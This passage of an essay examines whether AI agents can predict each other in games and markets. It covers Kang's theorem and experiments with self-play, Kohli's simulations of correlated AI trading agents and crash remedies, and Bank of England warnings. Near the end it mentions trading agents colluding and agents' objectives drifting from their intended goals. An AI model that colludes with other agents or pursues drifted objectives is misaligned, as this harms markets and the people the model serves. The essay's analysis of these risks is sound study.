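A language model doesn't readily meet any of these conditions. Developers often keep secret a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Reading the weights wouldn't reveal whether the model will cooperate, because nobody has a general method for working out its decision from them without running it. The decision also depends on the prompt, the tools, the conversation so far and usually some randomness, so two agents with identical weights can choose differently.

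Simulation looks more promising, because an agent could run a copy of the other side's model. But it would also need the other side's private instructions, which negotiating companies have good reason to hide. The other agent might also behave differently if it suspects it is being simulated. A simpler solution would be to let the model negotiate and leave the final commitment to a short program that both sides can inspect.

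Readable code is a weakness in competitive games like matching pennies, where a predictable player loses.

### Learning to predict instead of knowing

Agents that can't read each other's code can still learn from experience. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studies agents that repeat a game indefinitely and see all past actions. Kang calls an agent "reasonably reasoning" if it meets two conditions:

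- It updates its beliefs about the others' strategies by Bayes' rule.
- Its plans eventually come close to a best response to those beliefs, in the situations that actually arise.

The agent may choose badly at first, and it doesn't matter how it would act in situations that never occur. Kang proves that if every agent meets these conditions and learns to predict the course of play, from some point on they behave almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. Accurate forecasts are enough, as they were for Ann when she chose against Bob, so the agents don't need to believe anything about each other's rationality.

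The second condition is weak because language models choose partly at random. Kang treats a model as an agent that samples one hypothesis about the other's strategy from its current beliefs and best-responds to that hypothesis alone. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most the probability that two such samples would differ. This limit is 0.18 when the agent believes two hypotheses at 90% and 10%, and about 0.02 at 99% and 1%. The randomness therefore matters less as evidence builds up.

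Learning settles down even when each agent is trying to predict another agent that is also learning. Kang explains that this is because a strategy specifies an action for every possible history. An opponent that changes its actions as it learns is still following one fixed rule for turning past play into the next action, and the agent is learning that rule.

This answer makes it harder to satisfy another assumption, that the agent's initial beliefs give some probability to what the others really do. For agents that draw hypotheses, Kang assumes a finite list of candidate strategies that includes the true one. Past play must also eventually rule out every candidate that calls for a different response than the true strategy does. But if the true strategy includes the opponent's way of learning, a list of simple rules may not contain it. An agent that meets an unfamiliar model may have no candidate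 that fits, and a developer that updates the model partway through the interaction changes the rule the model follows.

Kang also excludes a class of competitive games that includes rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, and the theorem puts no limit on how long the learning takes. The bubbles in Saxena and colleagues' markets could form within seven periods, which may be too soon for such learning to help, and the victim of a successful first strike has no later rounds to learn from.

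### The experiments offered for the theorem

Kang tested the theorem with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small model with public weights. Two copies played five games: the prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game, a pricing game with promotions, a game about helping someone who may shirk, and a game about selling goods of uncertain quality. Each of the 20 runs per game lasted at least 200 rounds, and Kang scored rounds 190 to 200.

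The model used one of three procedures. It chose directly with its reasoning switched off, it predicted the opponent's next action and responded to it, or it drew a hypothesis about the opponent's whole strategy and compared long-term plans against it. The table shows the range of scores across the five games.

| | Direct choice | Predict the next action | Draw a hypothesis and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
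| Any equilibrium | 0% to 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperative target | 0% | 0% | 99.5% to 100% |
| Any equilibrium, payoffs unknown | 69% to 100% | 60% to 100% | 90.5% to 100% |
| Cooperative target, payoffs unknown | 0% to 10% | 0% to 15% | 73% to 79% |

In the first row, the direct method failed only in the game about uncertain quality. But "any equilibrium" is an easy standard, since even mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma counts as a success.

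The cooperative target looks like a harder test, and planning clearly made a difference. But the prompt contained much of the answer, since it described the cooperative strategy and instructed the model to expect its opponent to follow it. Kang therefore interprets success as the ability to carry out a target once favorable beliefs are in place. The planning procedure also did part of the model's reasoning by simulating candidate plans and picking the best.

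In all these experiments, the model faced a copy of itself that used the same procedure. The results are weak evidence about agents from different developers, because the forecasting markets showed how differently a model can behave in a mixed population. The experiments also didn't test whether a model could discover a cooperative strategy that nobody had described to it.

Agents can also settle into an unsafe equilibrium. A bank run in which everyone withdraws is an equilibrium, and so is an arms race. Agents that learn to predict each other perfectly can stay in a bad equilibrium indefinitely.

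### Shared models and shared mistakes

Giving every agent the same model would be another way to reduce doubt, since copies can predict each other more easily. But copies tend to share mistakes, and shared mistakes don't cancel out the way independent ones mostly do.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, estimates how much independence is left when AI agents manage investments for many clients. One provider accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, so two randomly chosen users have a 66% chance of using the same provider. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in an agent's views comes from its client's circumstances. Of the rest, 48% is common to all providers. The correlation between two agents' views is therefore

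0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49.

However many agents there are, their average view then varies as much as the average of about two independent decision-makers (1/0.49). Even if every agent had a different provider, the equivalent number would rise only to 3.5, because the models share so much.

Kohli tested whether so little independence would cause market-wide crashes, using a simulation calibrated to the returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022. AI agents managed 5% of the market. Half of them cut their holdings automatically when prices became volatile, and 30% did so after large losses. In the main scenario, the agents' trades pushed the whole market down by about 1.4% over five days in the worst 1% of cases.

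| Change to the system | Effect on the worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Different trigger settings for different clients | −52% |
| A cap on AI trading when it gets heavy | −35% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The effect of having more providers was too small to distinguish from zero. Agents with similar opinions mostly move money from one stock to another, which can distort individual prices but involves little net selling. The whole market falls when automatic rules prompt many clients to sell everything at once. The combined measures reduced the falls by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, with no measurable cost to clients.

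The best remedy also depends on what triggers the rule. Varying the settings worked much better for rules triggered by volatility, while spreading out the trades worked better for rules triggered by losses.

Having more providers did help when one of them failed. Kohli simulated false bad news that reached only one provider's customers. The market fell by about 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false news reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% in both cases.

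Kohli's agents have no beliefs about each other. They sell when a threshold is crossed, so making them certain of each other's rationality would change nothing. The simulation replaces language models with fixed rules and leaves out traders who might anticipate the selling. Such traders could soften a fall by buying or worsen it by selling first. Selling first would be easier if they knew exactly where everyone's triggers were.

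### Warnings from the Bank of England

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has raised similar concerns. In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum in June, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond alike to "the same prompts or triggers". She added that the danger would be greater if the agents' objectives drifted from their original goals or from those of public policy. Trading firms currently use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but she said this could change quickly.

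Kohli's results suggest that prompts and triggers need separate attention, because agents with different models can still share a trigger. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has become more worried about AI. His *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) explored how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. In October 2025, he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, though he named herding as a potential one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England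 warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). That month, the committee also examined what might happen when agents at different institutions interact or respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

The two officials' concerns can conflict. Agents that can predict each other well may be better at avoiding accidental crises, but they may also collude more easily.

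Breeden raised the possibility of safeguards like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Such safeguards would not depend on agents trusting each other's reasoning. But Subrahmanyam (1994) showed in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* that traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it. It may be better if safeguards are seldom needed. In Kohli's simulation, the cap on AI trading took effect on 14.6% of days when it was the only measure, and on 0.7% of days when clients also had different triggers and spread out their trades.
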